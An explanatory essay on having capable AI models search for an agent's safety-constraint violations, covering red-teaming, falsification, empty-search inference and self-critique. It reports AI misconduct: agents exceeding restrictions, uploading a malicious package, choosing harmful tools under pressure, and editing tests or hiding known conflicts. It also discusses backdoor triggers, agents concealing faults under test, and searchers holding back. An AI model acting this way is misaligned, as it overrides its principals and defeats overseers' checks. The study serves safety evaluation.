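# Using a capable AI agent's own search to find violations of its safety constraints

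## What it means for an AI agent to search for its own violations

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. It reads the information available to it, takes an action such as sending an email or paying a bill, and uses the result to choose its next action. Most agents now run on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The people who deploy an agent usually give it rules it must never break, and they want to know, preferably before it starts work, whether it would break them under any circumstances. One way to find out is to have a capable model, possibly the agent itself or a copy of it, search for such circumstances.

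### A purchasing agent with two rules

An agent that buys office supplies for a company might be able to read suppliers' emails, look things up in the company's databases, and make payments. It must not send customer records outside the company or spend more than $500 without a manager's approval. Each of these is a *safety constraint*, a rule precise enough that someone can recognise a breach. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations the agent met and actions it took, such as one working day from the first request for printer toner to the last payment. A trajectory that breaks a constraint is a *violation*.

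Making a rule precise enough is harder than it seems. Suppose the agent buys $800 worth of chairs as two orders of $400. Whether this is a violation depends on whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole purchase, which the rule doesn't specify. The other rule is even harder to make precise. Emailing the whole customer table to a supplier clearly breaks it, but sending a delivery note with one customer's name and address might not.

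The *searcher* is the model or program that looks for violations, and the *target* is the system whose violations it looks for. The *judge* decides whether a reported violation is real. For the spending limit, the judge can be a few lines of code that compare payments with approvals. Judging the delivery note requires a person or another model. A single model can fill all three roles. For example, the company can ask its purchasing agent to describe a day on which it would overspend, and then ask it whether that day really breaks the rule.

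The search examines the whole trajectory because single actions often look harmless. Either $400 order, for example, would pass on its own. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes checking whether a plain model's output is correct from checking whether an agent behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty, given its constraints.

Real agents already overstep in similar ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

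### From aircraft to chatbots

Much of this vocabulary comes from engineers who test aircraft, cars and robots. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the problem in a form that fits the purchasing agent with little change. A searcher chooses a series of disturbances *x*, meaning whatever it is free to vary in the target's surroundings. For a car that might be a pedestrian stepping into the road; for the purchasing agent it might be a price, or the wording of a supplier's email. Target and surroundings together turn the disturbances into a trajectory *f*(*x*). If *ψ* stands for the constraint, *falsification* is the task of finding

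*x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ *ψ*,

that is, a series of disturbances whose trajectory does not satisfy the constraint. (A language-model agent usually picks its words partly at random, so the same *x* can lead to different trajectories and the searcher may have to try it several times.)

One example constraint in the survey is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The spending rule, that the agent never makes a payment above $500 without approval, has the same form. One concrete run is enough to refute rules like these, under which some bad event never happens. It isn't enough to refute a rule that a good event will eventually happen, such as the toner arriving, because the toner may still arrive tomorrow.

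When failures are rare, trying disturbances at random wastes most of the effort. Engineers therefore score each run by how close it came to a breach and steer the search towards the closest ones. For aircraft, the score can be the distance at closest approach. For the spending rule, it could be the largest unapproved payment, so a run that reached $480 would be worth altering slightly and trying again. The rule about customer records has no obvious score like this, which is one reason to want a searcher that can understand an email.

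By 2020, some of the search programs could themselves learn. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among the methods in use. The alternative to searching was to prove that no disturbance could cause a breach. Corso and colleagues note that these proofs must cover every possible execution and often scale poorly. Such proofs had worked for small neural networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large.

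Language-model researchers took their name for this activity, *red-teaming*, from the military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to Cold War simulations that the United States ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. At first, chatbot red teams were mostly people who wrote awkward questions by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that this was too expensive to produce many tests or varied ones, and they used a language model to write the tests instead.

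The researchers tested a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the searcher, generating questions from a prompt that began a numbered list of questions to ask someone. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies, judged the chatbot's answers. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the searcher by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply it drew. At the most aggressive setting the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Training had led the searcher to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which worked, and it largely stopped generating other kinds of question.

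So versions of one model filled all three roles. Perez and colleagues recognized that biases in the searcher narrow the range of tests and that biases in the judge can hide failures. They offered the method as a complement to manual testing and did not expect it to find every failure.

### Why use the agent's own ability

There are far more cases to test for an agent than for a chatbot. If the purchasing agent can take any of 20 actions at each of 30 steps, there are about 10³⁹ possible sequences of actions, not counting variations in the wording of suppliers' emails. Nobody can write tests for more than a tiny fraction of them.

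People cannot even read all the runs that have already happened. After several Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic widened its search for similar incidents to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, though the runs behind the known incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. METR, an independent evaluator, had fewer transcripts to review when it investigated a break-in by a group of OpenAI's agents. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on AI help (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). AI-run searches can also miss incidents. An earlier one at Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts,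 one of which contained a fourth incident.

Volume alone would justify using a program, though perhaps only a simple one. The argument for a capable one is that weak searchers miss violations. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using 50 harmful requests and four attack methods that imitate human persuasion. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam for models. The attack success rate fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, and rapidly once the target's score was higher.

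Part of that fall may be good news, since more capable targets may be safer. Comparing attackers on the same target is more informative. Stronger attackers generally succeeded more often, so the weaker ones had missed failures that were already there. However, four early Llama models, from Meta, resisted far better than their scores would predict, so safety training matters separately from ability. Talking a chatbot into a harmful answer is also a different task from finding a situation in which a purchasing agent breaks its constraints. Still, weaker searchers seem likely to miss failures there too. If the target can hide a customer table inside an image file and the searcher never thinks of image files, the search will miss that violation.

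Human searchers have the same problem. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) collected 38,961 human-written attacks and found that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while other kinds of model showed no such trend. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will succeed less often as targets improve. A developer testing its strongest model has no stronger model to use as the attacker, so the closest match in ability is the model itself.

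### How close the searcher is to the target

"The model itself" can mean several arrangements. In the closest one, the same model is both the searcher and the target, within the same conversation. For example, the purchasing agent pays an invoice, and the user then asks it whether the payment broke a rule. The agent has the full history, including whatever reasoning led it to pay.

A developer can instead ask *the same model in a fresh conversation*, without the earlier history, which can change the answer considerably. In one of the incidents above, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the outputs from that run one at a time, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system.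 The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but something about the long run had distorted its interpretation.

The next case is *a copy trained to attack*. Ordinary models often refuse to help with red-teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned their attackers on close to 1,500 harmful examples to remove these refusals. A developer can go further and reward the copy for every failure it causes, as the Gopher team did. Such a copy keeps much of the original's knowledge but behaves differently.

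An earlier version of the target is often the practical choice because it exists before the new model does. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a series of attack models, each stronger than the last, that the company used in training successive releases. Earlier versions also serve as judges. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the behaviour of its successors up to GPT-5.4.

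The searcher least closely related to the target is *a model from another developer*. Many of the 600 pairs were of this kind, with open models such as Qwen attacking models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because an outside model has less in common with the target, it is less likely to repeat the target's mistakes or cover for it. It may also be weaker and have less information about how the target works.

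### Five ways to search

Whichever model does the searching, it can go about it in one of five main ways:

- In *self-critique*, a model reads a run or an answer, often one it has just produced, and judges whether it breaks a constraint.
- In *planning*, the agent looks ahead in a simulator, or in a learned predictor of what follows each action, for a sequence of actions that ends in a breach.
- In *automated attack*, a model writes inputs meant to make the target fail, as in Anvil, which Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, describe as Anthropic's system for having Claude hunt for weaknesses in the company's own models.
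- *AI auditors* stage test situations for the target or read the logs of its past runs, and Anthropic names Petri as one such tool.
- In *proof search*, a model looks for a mathematical proof that no run can break the constraint, and a simple program checks the proof, an approach that language models are making feasible for much larger software, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*.

### What the agent could do and what it would do

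Suppose the company asks its purchasing agent to plan a leak, and the agent proposes hiding the customer table in an attachment to an invoice. The company has learned something about what the agent could do if it tried, and can act on that at once, for instance by blocking attachments. But it has learned very little about whether the agent would do this while buying toner.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) aims to correct this with a mathematical model for estimating propensities, such as risk aversion, from a system's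 choices.

Testing whether a model will choose to commit a violation, separately from whether it can, requires making the violation easy. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave each model a safe tool and a harmful one, and told it that either would complete the task. The harmful tool came with an explicit warning about its consequences. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the pressure rose, for example through a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for choosing harmful tools under pressure. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, with the warning unchanged. Using the harmful tool took little skill, so these scores reflect the models' choices rather than their ability. They are not rates for everyday use, where the safe option normally works.

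A test of ability can also accidentally produce evidence about conduct. To measure Claude Mythos 5's hacking skill, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The task was an attack, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, conditions that few office agents will meet.

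The company would want to know the probability of failure. Corso and colleagues treat estimating it as a separate task from falsification, which requires only one *x* that leads to a breach, however unlikely that *x* is. The probability of failure is an average over every *x*, weighted by how often each occurs in practice, so estimating it for an agent requires a sample of how the agent is used.

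Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took such a sample. They kept the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They compared this method with OpenAI's existing tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the sample of real use correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the troublesome prompts, which is close to chance. Hard cases seem to be a poor guide to ordinary frequency, even when they come from real users. The sampling method also made large errors, including underestimating the eventual rate of one form of cheating in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. The team attributed this mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

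A low violation rate in ordinary use does not show what an agent could do, which matters most when someone else chooses the inputs. OpenAI used its attack model against an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, the attacker got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Counting the agent's mistakes over months of ordinary snack purchases would have given little protection against this, because the attacker could search for a message that worked.

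## What a found violation proves and what an empty search does not

Suppose a searcher reports that the purchasing agent pays a $620 invoice without approval when the supplier's email mentions that the manager is on leave. The company can check this without trusting the searcher. It can restart the agent in a test office, send it the same emails in the same order, and use a few lines of code to compare the payments with the approvals. If the unapproved payment appears in even one of 20 replays, the agent can break the rule, regardless of the searcher's skill, luck or motives.

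If the searcher reports that it found nothing, the company has no case to replay. It can only ask how many situations the searcher tried, whether the searcher would have noticed a breach, and whether it was really looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often evade red teams, especially those with limited access or resources. The exception is a mathematical proof that no run can break the rule, which the company can check.

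A found violation is limited evidence too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that optimising for a bad behaviour can turn up instances too rare to matter in practice. The test office may also differ from the real one, where the bank might have refused the payment. But the company can investigate both doubts because it has a specific case to examine.

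### How far an empty search should lower the estimate

Suppose that before any search, the company assigns probability *p* to the agent having a fault that leads to violations. If the fault exists, the search finds it with probability *r*, the search's *recall*. More generally, recall is the share of existing violations that a search finds. Assume also that the judge rejects every false alarm, so a search of an agent without the fault always comes back empty.

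An empty search can then come about in two ways. Either the fault exists and the search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or there was no fault, which has probability 1 − *p*. Together these make 1 − *pr*. The probability that a fault exists after an empty search is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.9, this is 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. With *r* = 0.5, it is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. The company would receive the same report in both cases.

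In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a more general version that drops the assumption about false alarms. If a search reports a failure with probability *q*₁ when the model is unsafe and *q*₀ when it is acceptable, an empty result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). For *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. If both are 0.9, the odds stay the same. A reader therefore can't judge from a high attack success rate alone how much an empty search should lower the odds, because the same attack might succeed as often against an acceptable model.

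A single recall figure can also be misleading. Suppose the 30% consists of 27% ordinary faults, such as misreading an invoice in a foreign currency, and 3% concealed ones, where the agent hides its breaches or behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose also that the search has a recall of 0.9 for the ordinary faults but only 0.1 for the concealed ones.

| State of the agent | Before the search | Chance of an empty search | Product | After an empty search |
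|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 27% | 0.1 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Concealed fault | 3% | 0.9 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| No fault | 70% | 1 | 70% | 92.8% |

After the empty search, the total risk is about 7%, and concealed faults account for half of it, up from a tenth. A company that had measured recall only on ordinary faults would have calculated a total of 4%. The probability of a concealed fault rose slightly, from 3% to 3.6%, because the search ruled out most ordinary faults but few concealed ones.

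Repeating the search makes the imbalance between ordinary and concealed faults worse. If a second search has the same recall, misses faults independently of the first, and also finds nothing, the probability of an ordinary fault is about 0.4% and that of a concealed fault is 3.3%, or nine tenths of the remaining risk. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since similar searchers tend to miss the same things.

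### Clean runs and rare failures

The formula concerns whether a fault exists. To estimate how often the agent fails, a company can run it on randomly chosen working days and count the failures. If the agent fails on a fraction *f* of days, the probability of *n* clean days is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the *rule of three*. After *n* clean days, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

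After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 10,000 violations. The company would need 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to one violation in ten million.

Medicine has long had the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the rule of three for such trials and asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to use the rule, although it can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The bound is the highest rate compatible with the clean runs at that confidence level, and the true rate may be far lower.

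A different calculation gives the chance of at least one failure in use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *m* clean test runs, the probability of at least one failure in the next *n* uses is then *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). If the agent has as many uses as it had tests, this is about one half. With 3,000 tests and ten million uses, it is 99.97%. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it assigns no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, which an agent might well have if its payment tool enforces the $500 limit. But without a reason like that to think the rate is zero, a few thousand clean runs are weak evidence that millions of uses will be free of failures.

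These calculations all require independent runs that resemble real use. Test cases often come in families of near-copies, which carry less information than the same number of independent cases. Under the standard correction that Kaur applies, 3,000 cases in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry as much information as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an attacker, each written in response to the last reply, as one trial. And if the tests differ from real use in some unknown way, the clean runs place no limit on the real failure rate. Kaur found that prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' questions.

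Kaur also shows that clean runs can be stronger evidence than a failure when the question is about rates. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and 520 prompts produce no harmful output. At 1%, about five harmful outputs would be expected, so the clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single harmful output would also have favoured the lower rate, but only by about 7 to 1. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. The failure moves the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, while a clean result moves them towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.3. For a rule that the agent must never break, one replayed failure is still decisive.

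### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Samples of real use are often too small to catch rare failures. The replay method that Williams and colleagues tested can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of a million. Automated attack can find such failures, but it changes the mix of inputs, so its success rate doesn't measure how often they happen in real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe this as the central difficulty in measuring rare behaviour.

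Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared. A question the model almost always refuses still has a small probability of drawing a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*, and they based their predictions on it. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would not refuse any request to write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of the experiments, they computed the probability that the target model assigned to one particular harmful answer, or to a keyword within it. This let them measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

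The forecast depends on how the worst question gets worse as the number of questions grows. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *P* into a score *ψ* = −log(−log *P*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above *ψ* falls roughly along a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

Fitting *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test and extending the line to *S* = 1/*n* gives the expected score of the worst of *n* questions.

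Each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same ratio. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for 10,000 questions and about one in 60 for 100,000. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 questions could then fail fairly readily on a question someone asks after release.

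When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the worst question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they make a model look safer than it is. The team also forecast how often different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, though only on multiple-choice questions.

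That is good accuracy for such a small test, but it is weaker evidence about an agent's violations. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test questions came from the same source as the later ones, whereas real attackers change their questions when the old ones fail. More fundamentally, the line extends a trend among the ten worst questions in the test. If the purchasing agent leaks data only in a situation unlike anything in the test, those ten questions may show no sign of it.

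Other methods estimate rare failures more directly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked several models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each question once, using its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

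Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so they made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from that version, and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an answer. With this technique, called *importance sampling*, they estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and each estimate applies to only one question.

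Eshra and colleagues use a method that needs only the model's answers. They raise the threshold for bad behaviour in stages, keep the inputs whose answers reach each threshold, and generate variations on them. If a tenth of the inputs reach the threshold at each of three stages, the final behaviour has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts, and caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

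### Violations that no searcher can stage

Sampling cannot find some violations, however many samples are drawn, because nobody can produce the situation that triggers them. Hubinger discusses an example from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose the purchasing agent behaves perfectly until an email contains those primes, and then sends out the customer table. The agent can check for the trigger with one multiplication, but even a searcher that knew exactly how the agent worked could not trigger the violation without factoring the number. Someone may publish the factors one day, though, and anyone could then put them in an email.

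The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. For example, an agent could wait for an instruction carrying a valid digital signature that the company can't forge because it belongs to an outside organisation. Less contrived cases include future situations that nobody can yet predict in enough detail to simulate.

Christiano's proposed answer was to let the searcher submit a description, such as "an email that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of a real input. An overseer would judge whether the agent would behave unacceptably in a situation fitting that description, and training would penalise the agent if so. Hubinger develops this idea under the name *relaxed adversarial training*. It works only if the agent can realistically behave well under every permitted description, and if the searcher can easily find a bad one whenever one exists. These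 requirements conflict because broad descriptions help the searcher, but one like "a situation in which the agent leaks the customer table" would count against every agent, however safe.

Hubinger's solution is to weight each description *α* by how likely it is to come true, and to approximate the overall risk by the worst one:

P(violation) ≈ the largest value, over all *α*, of P(*α*) × P(violation | *α*).

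If one working day in 1,000 fits a description and the agent would leak data on half of those days, the description contributes 0.05% (1/1,000 × 1/2) to the estimated risk. If both estimates are right, this product cannot exceed the true risk, and it equals the true risk if the description covers every violation. The circular description also becomes harmless, because its probability is close to zero for a safe agent.

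The two estimates are hard to obtain. The overseer has to know how likely each situation is after release and predict what the agent would do with emails that nobody can write. It can't run the agent on those emails, so it would have to examine the agent's internal workings with tools that a deceptive agent could not fool. A trigger can be well disguised because it is computationally hard in general to tell whether two circuits do the same thing.

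Hubinger would build the overseer from the agent itself, with extra resources and, at least at first, people to help it. Such an overseer should have all the information about triggers that the agent has. But if the agent is untrustworthy, the overseer may be too, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. One suggested remedy is to use an earlier version of the agent that the developers still trust. Even then, a violation found by a relaxed search is less convincing, because the company can't replay a description and has to trust the overseer's judgement.

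### What a sound inference needs

A company needs a precise constraint, an independent judge and a realistic test setting to act on a found violation. To rely on an empty search, it must also have measured what share of violations the search finds, and the agent must actually be trying to find them.

- *A precise constraint* is needed because recall has no definite value until someone decides whether cases like the split chair order count as violations. Failure rates depend on the definition too. As Kaur notes, a stricter scoring rule raises the measured harm rate without any change in the model.

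- *An independent judge* has no reason to overlook what the searcher or the target would like to hide. The judge's mistakes also reduce recall. If the searcher provokes 90% of the possible violations and the judge recognises 80% of those, the search as a whole finds 72%. Williams and colleagues separate these sources of error when they divide coverage into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem.

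- *A faithful test setting* leads the agent to behave as it would at work. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to say which conversations came from tests. It picked out 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones, but nearly 100% of those from traditional tests. Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools have to respond convincingly. When OpenAI gave the model that simulated the tools access to the original files and past tool responses, another model could barely tell simulated runs from real ones. Faithfulness also matters for estimating rates: Williams and colleagues calculate that a perfectly faithful setting would have reduced their largest error for GPT-5.4 to about 2.5-fold.

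- *Measured recall* requires cases where the answer is known, such as flaws that the company has planted itself. Kaur recommends running the search on a reference model known to have the problem, and observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their searches succeed against them. The company needs a separate figure for each kind of fault, since a recall of 0.9 for ordinary faults says nothing about concealed ones.

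- *A searcher that tries* is necessary because a searcher that holds back can return the same empty report as one that looked everywhere. If there is only an even chance that a searcher with a recall of 0.9 made a real effort, its effective recall is 0.45. The company's 30% then falls to about 19%, instead of 4%. Planted flaws will expose the lack of effort only if the searcher can't tell them from real ones.

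## Self-critique: a model judging its own work

The way to search for violations with the least computation is to ask the agent that has just written a plan whether the plan breaks a rule. The agent already has the task, the rules and the plan in its context (the text it can currently read), so the check takes only one more reply. Coding agents often review their own changes this way before anyone accepts them.

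### Produce, criticise, then revise or block

Suppose a manager asks the purchasing agent to send $30 gift boxes to 40 customers. The agent plans to place three orders of $400 and email the supplier the customer table so that the supplier can print the delivery labels. The agent then criticises the plan against each rule. If it does this well, it will recognise that the three orders amount to one unapproved purchase of $1,200 and that the customer table would leave the company. The agent can then revise the plan by asking the manager to approve the full amount, having the boxes delivered to the office and printing the labels there. Alternatively, the software that runs the agent can block the plan and pass it to a person.

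If the agent keeps revising until the critic has no more objections, bad plans are more likely to be accepted when their faults are ones the critic misses. Suppose the critic accepts every good plan and misses 10% of bad ones. When each new draft has a 10% chance of being bad, about 1% of accepted plans are bad. But if the task is hard to do within the rules and 90% of drafts are bad, the same critic accepts a set of plans of which 47% are bad. If the company instead blocks this harder task at the first objection, the agent carries out a bad plan only 9% of the time.

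The loop became well known as a training method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless chatbot without having people label harmful answers. They gave a helpful model requests such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, which it often answered. They then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer to remove the harmful content. Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. After four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, the researchers trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

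The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content, but the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, even those from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. When the researchers skipped the criticism and asked directly for a rewrite, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. A good rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly identified the fault. This hardly matters for training, where the goal is better answers, but a company looking for violations needs accurate criticisms.

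### Detecting a flaw and stating it

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) measured three abilities separately. *Generation* is producing a good answer. *Discrimination* is telling whether an answer has flaws, which the models did by giving a probability of "yes". *Critique* is stating in words what the flaw is. The researchers trained each model on all three together, so they expected that any mistake a model could detect when answering, it could also detect when critiquing.

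To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and then selected one. For discrimination, they selected the answer the model judged less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticised each answer, a person or program checked the criticisms, and the researchers selected the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly 60% of the time and makes two independent attempts at each sum. A perfect selector would pick a correct answer whenever at least one attempt was correct, which is 84% of the time. If selecting by the model's own judgement gives a correct answer 78% of the time and selecting by its criticisms gives one 70% of the time, the eight-point gap suggests that the model detects some flaws it does not report.

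The main task was summarising one aspect of a text. Four others had answers a program could check: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT), alphabetising words, and answering questions from RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and 3-SAT but did worse on addition and RACE. On summaries, the gap between the two stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had subtler flaws.

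These gaps have other possible explanations. A model may recognise the style of a careless writer and guess that a summary is flawed without having found the flaw. Critique also had an advantage, because the outside check discarded invalid criticisms, so the model could try objections it had little confidence in. Still, the company can easily ask its purchasing agent for both a probability and a reason. If the agent gives an 80% chance of a breach but mentions only a missing invoice number, someone should read the plan.

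The model's criticisms also helped people find flaws that a writer had deliberately hidden in a summary. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% of the time without them.

Some current agents notice problems in their own work but leave them out of their reports. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. One task asked for a palindrome checker that ignored punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

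Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes, either by editing the tests or by writing code that treated the contradictory case specially. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. These figures do not show whether the models withheld it deliberately, which would be a form of sandbagging. An imprecise rule was at least part of the problem, because none of seven models cheated in 280 further episodes after Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority.

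### Critics trained on planted bugs

OpenAI later trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Both started from the same GPT-4-family model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe the training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Knowing where the bugs were, they could tell which criticisms had found them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write the kind of criticism the contractors preferred.

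CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

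The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Criticisms with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false reports. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. False reports matter less when the judge can check them easily. The company can handle a long list of suspected overspends if a few lines of code can check each one, but not a long list of suspicions that require a lawyer to examine every delivery note.

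The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who reviewed flawless-rated answers without a criticism gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The tests with known bugs used short pieces of code, and planted bugs differ from natural ones, so neither result measures such a critic's recall on a long agent run.

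### Leniency towards one's own earlier words

CriticGPT read code that was presented as someone else's. An agent that reviews its plan in the same conversation reads it as its own earlier words. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this makes models more lenient. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three formats:

- In the *same-turn* format, the model wrote something, such as a code patch, and rated it within one reply.
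- In the *previous-turn* format, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the *baseline* format, the user presented the same patch in a fresh conversation.

Researchers call a model's judgement *on-policy* when the model has just produced the output it is judging, and *off-policy* when the output comes from elsewhere.

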